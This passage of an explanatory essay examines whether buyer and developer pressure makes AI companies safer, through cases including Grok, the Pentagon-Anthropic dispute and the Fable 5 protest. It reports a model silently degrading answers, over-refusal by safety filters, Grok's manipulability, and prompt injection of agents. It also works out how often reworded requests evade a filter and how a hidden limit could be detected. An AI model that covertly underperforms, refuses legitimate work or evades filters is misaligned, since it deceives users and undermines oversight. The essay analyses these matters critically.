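The supplier usually attaches a security audit report. The most common one in the United States is SOC 2, for which an accounting firm checks the supplier's security controls and, if the supplier chooses, its controls on availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report gives the results of tests of whether they worked over several months. Neither covers what a criminal could do with the model. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, comes closer because it requires a company to assess how its systems affect people and society. A certificate shows that the company has a process for these assessments, but not that a particular model is safe.

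The insurer then checks the data terms to see whether the supplier will train models on the letters, how long it will keep them and which employees can read them. The insurer's interests here can conflict with other people's. A supplier that keeps prompts for 30 days can search them for signs of misuse, but the insurer may prefer one that deletes them at once.

Lawyers decide who pays if the model leaks data or copies protected text, and they usually negotiate a limit on the supplier's liability. Smaller customers rarely get to negotiate. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* take effect as soon as a school or teacher accepts them online or uses the service, so a teacher can have a contract with Anthropic that no lawyer at the school has read.

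Before signing, the claims department tests the model on a few hundred old letters and counts the mistakes. Some of the supplier's answers then become obligations in the contract. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets some of the terms for federal agencies. In a 2025 memo, it told them to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to make sure they can switch suppliers later.

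After signing, the insurer monitors outages, errors and changes to the model, and it usually repeats part of the review at renewal. Switching vendors is expensive by then, so the insurer's threat to walk away is more credible before it first signs than at renewal.

A buyer could ask about harm to other people at every stage. The questions in this table are illustrative and do not come from a particular form.

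| Stage | A question that protects the buyer | A question about harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Who can read our prompts? | Which dangerous abilities did you test for before release? |
| Audit report | Did your access controls work all year? | Has anyone outside the company checked your safety tests? |
| Data and training terms | Will you train on our data? | Did you have permission to use your training data? |
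| Legal approval | Who pays if the model copies protected text? | Which military uses do you allow? |
| Testing | How often does it get our tasks wrong? | Will it help someone attack a hospital's computers? |
| Contract | How much notice will you give before retiring a model? | May we leave if you weaken your safeguards? |
| Monitoring | How many hours was the service down? | How many people still work on safety? |

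The insurer has an obvious reason to ask the questions in the middle column, since it will bear the consequences of a bad answer. Those in the right-hand column matter to it mainly if a scandal at the supplier would embarrass it too. Its staff may also lack the knowledge to judge the answers. A security team can recognise a weak password policy, but few insurers employ anyone who could tell whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was good enough.

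The buyer's informal check on a supplier is the freedom to reject it for any reason, whereas suing over a broken contract is a formal check.

### What buyers say they worry about

Recent surveys suggest that buyers worry mostly about their own costs and risks. In Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 55% of organisations named reliability and made-up answers as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security; respondents could apparently choose more than one. Futurum, a research firm that advises technology companies, surveyed 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026 and presumably paid for the survey itself.

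Cost is another common complaint. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported that AI had cut costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Bain sells advice on getting more value from technology, so it benefits when companies believe they are getting too little. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to realize how much they were spending on Claude.

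Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, paid for a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders at companies that build with AI. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo found that better performance was the main reason for switching.

None of these results shows how buyers would weigh a supplier's harm to other people against price or quality. Respondents who are asked about obstacles to adopting AI will naturally answer about their own business. A better survey would have buyers choose between two similar models, one cheaper and the other from a company with better safety testing, and measure how large a discount it took to make them switch to the cheaper one. Even then, buyers might claim to care more about safety than their purchases would show.

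### Grok and the General Services Administration

The US government's purchases of Grok, xAI's chatbot, are an unusually public test of whether a supplier loses customers over misconduct. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. According to FedScoop, someone had apparently added an instruction telling the chatbot to "not shy away" from certain claims, and xAI later removed it.

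The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, was reportedly preparing a deal with xAI like those it had made with OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop, citing *Wired*, reported that the plan fell through after the antisemitic posts. Carahsoft, a company that resells technology to governments, also stopped listing xAI's products among its federal offerings. The GSA never confirmed that it had rejected Grok. It told FedScoop that it was considering all AI companies "equally" and that a model's absence did not mean it had made a final decision.

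Even in July, government agencies acted as separate customers. Within a week of the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A Pentagon representative told Fortune (2025) that the department was "excited to work" with the companies.

*Wired* later published an internal email in which a GSA official told staff to put Grok back on the list of approved purchases as soon as possible, on the White House's instructions. On 25 September, about eleven weeks after the posts, the GSA announced an agreement that let any federal agency buy Grok. The price was $0.42 per organisation until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT.

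At these prices, the company loses almost no revenue if an agency drops Grok. Its other benefits from the deal include an official endorsement and government employees who get used to Grok and may later want a paid version. The September agreement already pointed agencies towards what GSA (2025) described as an "upgrade path" to paid subscriptions, which have more features, higher usage limits and security aligned with the government's standards for cloud services.

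More than 30 advocacy groups objected to the government's use of Grok in the summer, and several Democratic lawmakers raised concerns with the GSA. Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, and its allies later asked OMB to withdraw Grok from federal agencies. A Tech Policy Press article supporting that request argued that the deployment broke the administration's own rules. An executive order requires government AI to be "truth-seeking, accurate, and ideologically neutral", and OMB's guidance directs agencies to stop using systems that cannot meet the required standards, but enforcement depends on government officials.

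A more serious scandal followed around the start of January 2026, when people on X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Several countries opened investigations or blocked the chatbot. On 12 January, while this was going on, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would soon operate on the Pentagon's networks. In February xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes.

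The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that GSA officials had raised safety concerns about Grok, and that an internal assessment had found it too easy to manipulate. If the report is right, the reviewers identified the problem, but their findings did not stop the Pentagon from going ahead. The same can happen in private companies when an executive who wants a product can overrule the people who tested it.

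Grok's history shows that bad conduct can delay a sale, though in this case only briefly. Elon Musk's ties to the administration make xAI an unusual supplier, and a company with the same record but no such ties might have waited longer. A bank or a school would also have had fewer political reasons to accept Grok again.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic had worked with the military since June 2024, under contracts that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to be allowed "all lawful uses" and said it could not let a private company dictate how the military used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. In late February 2026 the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead.

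The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous products out of government systems. Hegseth implied that companies doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told customers that it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. A contractor could keep using Claude in its payroll office, for example, but not in software it wrote for the Air Force.

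That line may be hard to follow in practice. A contractor whose engineers work on both civilian and military products would have to track who used Claude for what, and a cautious reviewer might find it simpler to ban Claude everywhere. Anthropic could therefore lose customers that the designation did not legally cover.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. A federal court in San Francisco heard its challenge to the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and a designation under a military purchasing law. The government based a second exclusion on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under that act.

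At a hearing in San Francisco in March, Judge Rita Lin said the government's actions looked like "an attempt to cripple Anthropic". Later that month she temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. In August she ruled largely in the company's favour. Nolan reported that the court found the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights, which protect speech from government punishment.

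In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on its use. The majority held that this definition, which sounds like a description of a foreign spy hiding a flaw in a computer chip, also covered Claude.

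Judge Gregory Katsas gave practical reasons why the department could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when it was needed. Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

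The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its information systems, including contractors' work on those systems. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the decision troubling because it widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of the rules. CCIA represents technology companies, which would face that uncertainty.

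On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Granting the request would normally set aside the September judgment but would not guarantee that Anthropic won.

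### How a review can punish restraint

A buyer has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a product will work in an emergency. Few people would want a supplier to be able to stop a military operation because it disagreed with a general about a contract's wording. But a restriction like the one that worried the Pentagon can look like a defect in a vendor review even though it also protects people outside the contract, such as Americans who do not want the government to use AI to watch them.

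Ordinary businesses can reach the same result without any political dispute. Suppose a company sends two models the same 1,000 harmless requests, and the more cautious model refuses 30 while the other refuses five. Reviewers will count 25 more failures for the cautious model, but they won't credit it for refusing to help criminals, because the company never made a criminal request. They will miss the benefit of a safeguard unless they deliberately test for dangerous behaviour.

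Some buyers do value limits on what a model will do. A school has reason to choose a model that refuses to produce sexual images of its pupils, because it is responsible for them and would be blamed if a chatbot produced such images. The Pentagon's position was different because the people under surveillance would not have been its customers or employees.

The federal government has tried to extend its preference to AI suppliers generally. In March 2026 the GSA proposed a standard clause under which they would license their systems for any lawful government purpose. A careless company could honestly sign this clause, but a company with Anthropic's limits on use could not, however good its security.

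Anthropic was excluded over a contract term, while xAI gained access to classified systems within weeks of a scandal over sexualised images. Customers punish different things depending on what they want. A government that wants fewer restrictions will use its buying power to get them, and a company that wants cheap, compliant software will do the same. Both decisions show that a powerful customer can push an AI company towards more risk, but politics clearly affected them, so they do not show how most buyers behave.

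Anthropic did not change its position, and said in its response to Hegseth's announcement that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change it. By the standard set out at the start, the Pentagon's pressure did not constrain the company's decision. It may still have influenced competitors, which could see what Anthropic lost by refusing and what OpenAI and xAI gained by agreeing.

### What Anthropic told its investors

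The cost to Anthropic of refusing the Pentagon's terms is hard to measure. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reported that government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 1% of that is $330 million. But in March it had told Judge Lin that its lost revenue that year could reach billions of dollars, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Most of a loss that large would have had to come from private customers.

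Anthropic was asking the court for urgent help when it gave that estimate, so it had a reason to stress the worst case. Its revenue then grew by 45% in the third quarter. Growth that fast can hide a modest loss of business customers but makes a mass departure very unlikely.

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that its reputation could suffer whatever the courts decide. It mentioned delayed, forgone and renegotiated purchases, which would have very different financial effects. A customer that signs a $1 million annual contract three months late costs Anthropic about $250,000, while one that never signs costs it $1 million a year. A customer that asks for extra protection may cost it nothing unless something goes wrong.

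Customers had a recent reason to want such protection. In June the Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied. The government later lifted the restrictions and the models returned, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A business that had built a product on Fable 5 might reasonably ask for a guaranteed substitute or the right to leave early. Either term would protect the buyer from another interruption without requiring Anthropic to be more or less careful about safety.

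The warnings do not measure any of these losses, and the word "could" in them covers a 1% chance as well as a 60% chance. Lawyers list every plausible risk because, under American securities law, investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important fact. A company that described a risk in advance is in a stronger position in court if its share price later falls.

Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing includes 93 pages of risks. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. SpaceX, for example, warned investors that worse relations with government agencies could harm its business. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, described such documents as mostly repetitive boilerplate but thought some parts deserved attention.

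Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing treats catastrophes, lost jobs and AI agents that act against instructions as risks to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a business school dean who keeps his own register of AI harms, proposed a second document about the risks to everyone else. Vendor reviews have much the same gap, since they cover risks to the buyer but not to other people.

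The warnings do not seem to have alarmed investors much. On 18 November, after both court rulings, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and sold about 956 million of them for roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the company's proposed range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Investors may have expected the dispute to cost the company money and still thought it was worth that much.

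A useful measure would compare the share of customers leaving among those that do military work and similar ones that don't. If 8% of Anthropic's customers that are defence contractors left in the six months after the designation, compared with 3% of other customers of the same size, the difference would be a fair first estimate of the designation's effect. Anthropic probably has the records to calculate this, but it has no obligation to publish them.

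A warning also doesn't mean the company will change its conduct. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried heightened risks, including reputational harm and sexual images made without people's consent. In the same passage, it described the modes as giving users more flexibility.

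## Whether developer pressure favours safety

Some customers want the flexibility that SpaceX was advertising, and would treat its removal as a fault. Developers can punish an AI company for being unsafe, restrictive or dishonest, and a change that answers one complaint can cause another. A filter that stops a model from discussing dangerous viruses may make the model safer, but it will also frustrate biologists. If the company hides the filter so that fewer people complain, it deceives its users.

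Developers tend to favour safety when a lack of it would hurt them. A business that lets an agent read its email does not want a stranger's message to take control of the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released that June reported the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to such attacks. Users also dislike agents that overstep. Anthropic's automated analysis of Claude Code sessions found a negative tone in about 1.4% of them, most often because the assistant had acted without permission.

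Fewer customers support a safeguard when it protects people other than themselves. In the Fable 5 protest, developers raised all of these complaints within two days. The protest shows which ones a company is most willing to answer.

### The hidden limit in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a filter triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

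A fourth safeguard covered the development of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, including work such as building the systems that train them or designing their chips. In the passage of the original system card that Willison copied, Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

Anthropic named several ways to apply the limit. It could change the user's prompt before the model processed it, or use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. It could also fine-tune a small set of parameters. It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

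Anthropic had disclosed the limit in the system card, though some reports gave the impression that it had told nobody. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described researchers noticing that Fable 5 quietly rerouted some requests to a lesser model, but the original version of the limit did not reroute these requests at all.

However, the disclosure was easy to miss. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the other three filters and promised to tell users whenever one triggered, but did not mention the fourth safeguard. A developer who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that every new limit was visible.

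Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It feared that Fable 5 would help other companies build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but terms do little to stop a company willing to break them. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic later described foreign adversaries as the main target.

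The case for secrecy was that a filter is easier to get around when people can see it. Suppose a filter misses one rewording in ten. A team that tries 20 rewordings has an 88% chance of getting at least one past the filter, and the notices on the others show which ones worked. If the filter is hidden, the team gets 20 answers and must work out which are at full strength. A visible filter therefore has to catch a wider range of requests to be equally hard to evade, so it will catch more harmless ones.

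### What the critics wanted

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". He said he could no longer trust Fable 5 for his own research, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter, as it had for biology.

Other critics cared more about the restriction itself. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher quoted by Goldman, joked that Claude would become "a bit dumb" when someone used AI to study Alzheimer's disease. The joke may exaggerate the restriction's reach, since Anthropic said it was aimed at frontier model development. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, denied that the policy was safe at all. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so AI would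 still advance and power would become more concentrated.

Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the episode strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov accused Anthropic of a double standard for training its models on the open internet while prohibiting others from training on Claude's output.

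These objections called for different remedies, and Anthropic provided only one of them.

| Objection | What would have answered it | Did the June change provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic deceived users about the answers they received | A notice each time | Yes |
| The limit blocked legitimate AI research | Dropping the limit or exempting such research | No |
| Anthropic kept for itself an ability it denied to others | Equal limits on its own research, or equal access | No |
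| Anthropic used safety to protect its lead | An independent check on its reasons | No |

By 11 June, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, in a statement quoted by Willison. According to the revised system card, developers using the API can choose to have Opus answer automatically instead of receiving a refusal.

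The protest therefore changed only how Anthropic enforced the restriction, and it may just have sped that change up. Anthropic had said that robust visible filters take time to build, so it might eventually have replaced the hidden limit without a protest.

The concession also required little of Anthropic, which gave up no safeguard and estimated that the limit affected very few organisations. Lost sales are unlikely to explain a reversal within two days. Who the critics were probably mattered more. Goldman noted that they included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company had also confidentially filed for its stock-market listing just over a week earlier.

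### More honest, but less safe?

The change clearly improved how Anthropic treated its users. A developer who sees a notice can rephrase the request, try another model or report a mistake. Osmani, a developer, thought it fair for Anthropic to keep the filter's workings secret, but still wanted a simple signal whenever it handled a request differently.

The notice also means users no longer have to wonder whether a hidden limit caused each poor answer, a doubt that was out of proportion to how often the limit applied. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and the limit weakens another 0.03%. The limit would then account for only about one poor answer in 170, but nobody outside the company could tell which one. A researcher who builds training systems every day would have more reason for suspicion than that average suggests. Mowshowitz thought triggering a visible filter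 ten times as often would be less disruptive than leaving so many users in doubt.

Visible fallbacks also make independent testing easier, though it still takes work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. With the original limit on frontier development, Fable 5 would have answered throughout, so there would have been no switch to find.

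The change arguably weakened a safety measure by making the filter easier to evade. A company trying to copy Anthropic's methods can now see which requests the filter catches and adjust its other requests to avoid it. Anthropic can respond by widening the filter, and it warned Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the safeguards. The protest may therefore have increased refusals for developers who wanted fewer.

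The loss of safety was probably small. Once Anthropic had described the hidden limit in a public document, any well-funded team the limit was meant to stop knew to look for it. Such a team could have tested for the limit by giving the same task to Fable 5 and another model and comparing the results. That would have been slower than reading a notice, so secrecy offered some protection, but not much against the most capable evaders. Only Anthropic has the records needed to measure how often each version stopped the work it was meant to.

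It is also uncertain how much safety the restriction provided. The public might benefit if it slowed down careless companies, but Howard's objection would be hard to answer if it mainly slowed down academics and small companies while Anthropic continued at full speed. Mowshowitz considered both motives likely and thought Anthropic was entitled to protect its product from competitors either way.

Anthropic attracted the criticism because it had described the limit in writing, so the protest gave other companies an incentive to disclose less. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced a silent intervention of this kind, and Mowshowitz pointed out that every AI company suppresses some answers invisibly through training. A competitor could respond by making its filters visible or by leaving them out of its system card. Leaving them out is easier and hard for outsiders to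 detect.

Critics can encourage honesty by judging a company less harshly if it discloses and corrects a bad policy than if they catch it hiding one. Several did so here. Lambert credited Anthropic for changing the policy quickly, although he said the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

### Do refusals drive users away?

Fable 5's visible filters also drew complaints, and they affected some users far more than others. Anthropic estimated that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most requests related to biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, complained that in Claude Code the filter often triggered on the first message.

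Security researchers had a similar problem. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because Opus was handling them. It did not report a separate Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, a test in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity filter blocks that kind of task. Security researchers had little reason to choose Fable 5, since it cost twice as much as Opus.

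Benchmark results in the system card show that the filters reduce performance more on some tasks than on others. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of the filters lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to approved partners.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

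The filters made almost no difference on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus, which removed about 70% of Fable 5's advantage. Whether developers found the filters a nuisance could therefore depend on the kind of work they did.

Anthropic responded to these complaints by vetting users. It planned to let approved biologists use the model without the biology filters, and already gave approved cyber defenders a version without the cybersecurity filters. Vetting can satisfy a large laboratory without giving everyone the same access, but it does less for independent researchers and small foreign companies, because they may struggle to get approval.

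Surveys confirm that refusals annoy people, but not that refusals are their main complaint. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025, mainly through Reddit and professional networks. Of the 170 who described their biggest frustration, 38 (22%) mentioned made-up answers and 26 (15%) mentioned censorship, including refusals of legitimate requests. Among the 26 users who rated Grok, its content policy was the most important reason for choosing it. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that some customers choose a company because it restricts them less.

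Complaints about Fable 5 were much easier to find than evidence that people left because of its filters. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* used spending records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. In about a month, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI.

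Ramp attributed this to price, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals may also have contributed, but the records can't be used to tell whether they did. The token figures also come from a smaller and slightly more technical group of firms than the one Ramp's main index covers. On that index, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%.

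Many businesses were avoiding Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5, but still buying from the company. Opus 4.8 alone accounted for 28% of spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to Ramp figures quoted by Willison. A developer who disliked Fable 5's filters could go back to Opus, pay half as much and remain a customer. This makes strict safeguards less risky for a company as long as it keeps selling an older model that needs fewer of them.

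The government's export restrictions make it even harder to find the effect of the protest in usage data. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for everyone on 12 June, three days after its release and a day after the revised system card. In Every's *Fable, Disabled* (2026), Dan Shipper said he had split his work about evenly between Claude and OpenAI's Codex before the shutdown, and moved almost entirely to Codex afterwards because the model was gone. Anthropic's share of usage on OpenRouter also fell by about three percentage points after the launch week, but by then Fable 5 was unavailable and a popular Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had just come out.

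A fairer test would start after Fable 5 returned and compare customers in biology and security with those in other fields. Both groups had lost the model during the shutdown and faced the same prices, but the biology and security customers ran into the filters far more often. If their spending on Anthropic fell more than the other group's, refusals would be a likely cause.

### What people say they value

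Survey answers about trust depend heavily on how researchers define it. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the results to represent such users nationally. Among the 592 respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher. Claude also ranked above Gemini, by 66% to 34%. But only 7% of all respondents used Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini.

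About 41% of people who had heard of Claude but did not use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. That gap is about 35 points, while the gap for ChatGPT was 24. Zou concluded that trust in Claude comes more from using it than from its reputation.

Using Claude may make people trust Anthropic more, but a single survey cannot establish this. People who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try Claude, and those who lost their trust may have stopped using it, so Claude's remaining users would trust the company more even if using Claude changed nobody's mind. Experience also mostly builds trust in the product, since someone who uses Claude for a year learns almost nothing about how Anthropic tests for biological weapons risk.

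Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled their conversations. Respondents valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, more than half the price of a typical subscription. They valued this more than keeping the conversations out of model training or avoiding sponsored answers.

This preference can conflict with safety. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of business customers' data from its most capable models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It said it would log all human access to the data and would not train on it. None of Zou's hypothetical subscriptions offered stronger safeguards for other people, so the experiment did not measure what users would pay for them.

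The survey by Awan and colleagues has the same gap. It asked people to rate nine possible reasons for choosing an assistant, including price, speed, answer quality and content policy, but not the company's safety record or ethics. ChatGPT users rated its interface highest, while Claude users rated its suitability for their work highest. Respondents could not have named good conduct as their main reason, so its absence from the results proves little.

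In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, developers named security or privacy concerns as the leading reason to reject a technology, followed by high prices and better alternatives. Security and privacy concerns give developers good reason to demand careful handling of their own data, but a company can meet that demand without protecting anyone else. The survey also found that more developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%), while 84% used the tools or planned to. A programmer can reasonably use a tool without trusting it if checking its work takes less time than doing the work alone.

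People also behave as if they distrust AI less than they say they do. In Zou's survey, only 35–37% of each leading assistant's users said they trusted AI in general, yet all of them had used an assistant in the past month. Nearly everyone was concerned about privacy, but people who knew a company's policy on training were more likely to protect themselves than people who were just worried. Clearer information might therefore change behaviour more than another scandal would, at least where users have something personal to lose.

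### Can good conduct sell?

Anthropic's growth in 2026 is the best-known evidence that developer pressure can favour safety. In February the company refused the Pentagon's terms on principle and lost a large government customer. Claude gained users during the QuitGPT boycott, and in April Anthropic overtook OpenAI in adoption among businesses on Ramp, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

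The timing gives this argument some support. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) put the company's share at 19.5% of businesses in January, up 2.8 points in a month. The share rose by an average of about five points a month over the next three months, so growth sped up after the dispute. This would happen if some businesses admired Anthropic's refusal or first heard of Claude because of it.

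But January's rise, which came before the dispute, was one of the largest since Ramp began tracking. Anthropic also released strong new models that spring. Its share grew more slowly from May to July, by about three points a month. Prices, models and availability were all changing as well, so the timing alone doesn't show that the Pentagon dispute caused the spring growth, just as it doesn't show that the Fable 5 protest caused the summer slowdown. Ramp's index also counts how many of its customers pay a company, so a business that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $2 million.

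The way people use Claude suggests that they choose it more for the product than for Anthropic's conduct. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of users who did coding tasks, nearly as many as ChatGPT's 39%, though its overall share was only 7%. Anthropic's conduct is the same whatever the task, so if it were the main attraction, Claude's popularity should be spread more evenly across tasks. Programmers may follow news about AI companies more closely than others do, which would explain part of the difference, but Claude's skill at coding is the simpler explanation.

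A customer choosing between equally useful models could pick the one from the better-behaved company, and a business that fears embarrassment may pay slightly more for good conduct. Trust may also attract customers who then stay because of the product. AI companies therefore have some reason to behave well, but much less reason to keep a safeguard that makes a model noticeably worse at the customer's work.

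## How long customers and developers remember

When thousands of Reddit communities closed in June 2023, Steve Huffman told his staff that the protest would pass, and it did. An AI company whose managers expect every protest to pass can do something unpopular and wait for customers to calm down. Danye Wang's study of more than 500 firms partly supports that expectation. According to the Tippie College of Business, reports of a firm's bad social or environmental conduct often reduced its store visits by less than one a day, and the effect did not last.

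Journalists and social media users may stop discussing a company's conduct, customers may stop disliking the company, and customers may go back to buying what they bought before, but these changes need not happen together. A developer may resent a company for years while paying it every month. Another may change models over a scandal and soon stop thinking about it, yet still use the new model two years later because switching back would mean rewriting every prompt.

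### How attention fades

Attention to an event usually falls quickly at first and then much more slowly. A simple model explains this by separating talk from records. Most talk about an event soon stops, but some of it leaves behind articles, court papers and encyclopedia entries, which lose readers more gradually.

Let N be the attention at the start, a the rate at which talk dies out, b the rate at which it turns into records, and c the rate at which the records lose readers. Attention after time t is

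S(t) = N × e^(−(a+b)t) + N × b / (a + b − c) × (e^(−ct) − e^(−(a+b)t))

The first term is attention from talk and the second is attention from records. Suppose a is 1 per month, b is 0.1 and c is 0.05. Attention that starts at 100 falls to about 39 after one month and 12 after three, but it is still about 5 after a year, when nearly all of it comes from records.

Citations of scientific papers and patents follow this kind of curve over years, as does online attention to songs, films and athletes. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) measured attention to events using daily views of English Wikipedia pages. Views fell by a roughly constant percentage each day at first, then by a shrinking percentage. They rose again after about a year, probably because of anniversaries. Critics of an AI company could use an anniversary to bring up a promise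 that most people had stopped discussing.

### Boycotts that had little lasting effect

The attention a boycott gets is a poor measure of what customers buy. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand, praised President Trump. Critics called for a boycott, and supporters organised a "buycott", a campaign to buy more. *Frontiers: Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) used consumers' purchase records to measure the effect on sales. The boycott received more coverage and more social media posts than the buycott, but Goya's sales rose by 22%, an increase that disappeared within three weeks.

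SciTechDaily reported that Goya's sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, but the first-time buyers there did not keep buying the brand. A modest boycott in heavily Democratic counties lasted up to eight weeks. Latino households, Goya's most valuable customers, did not cut their purchases, possibly because they were loyal to the brand or could not easily replace it.

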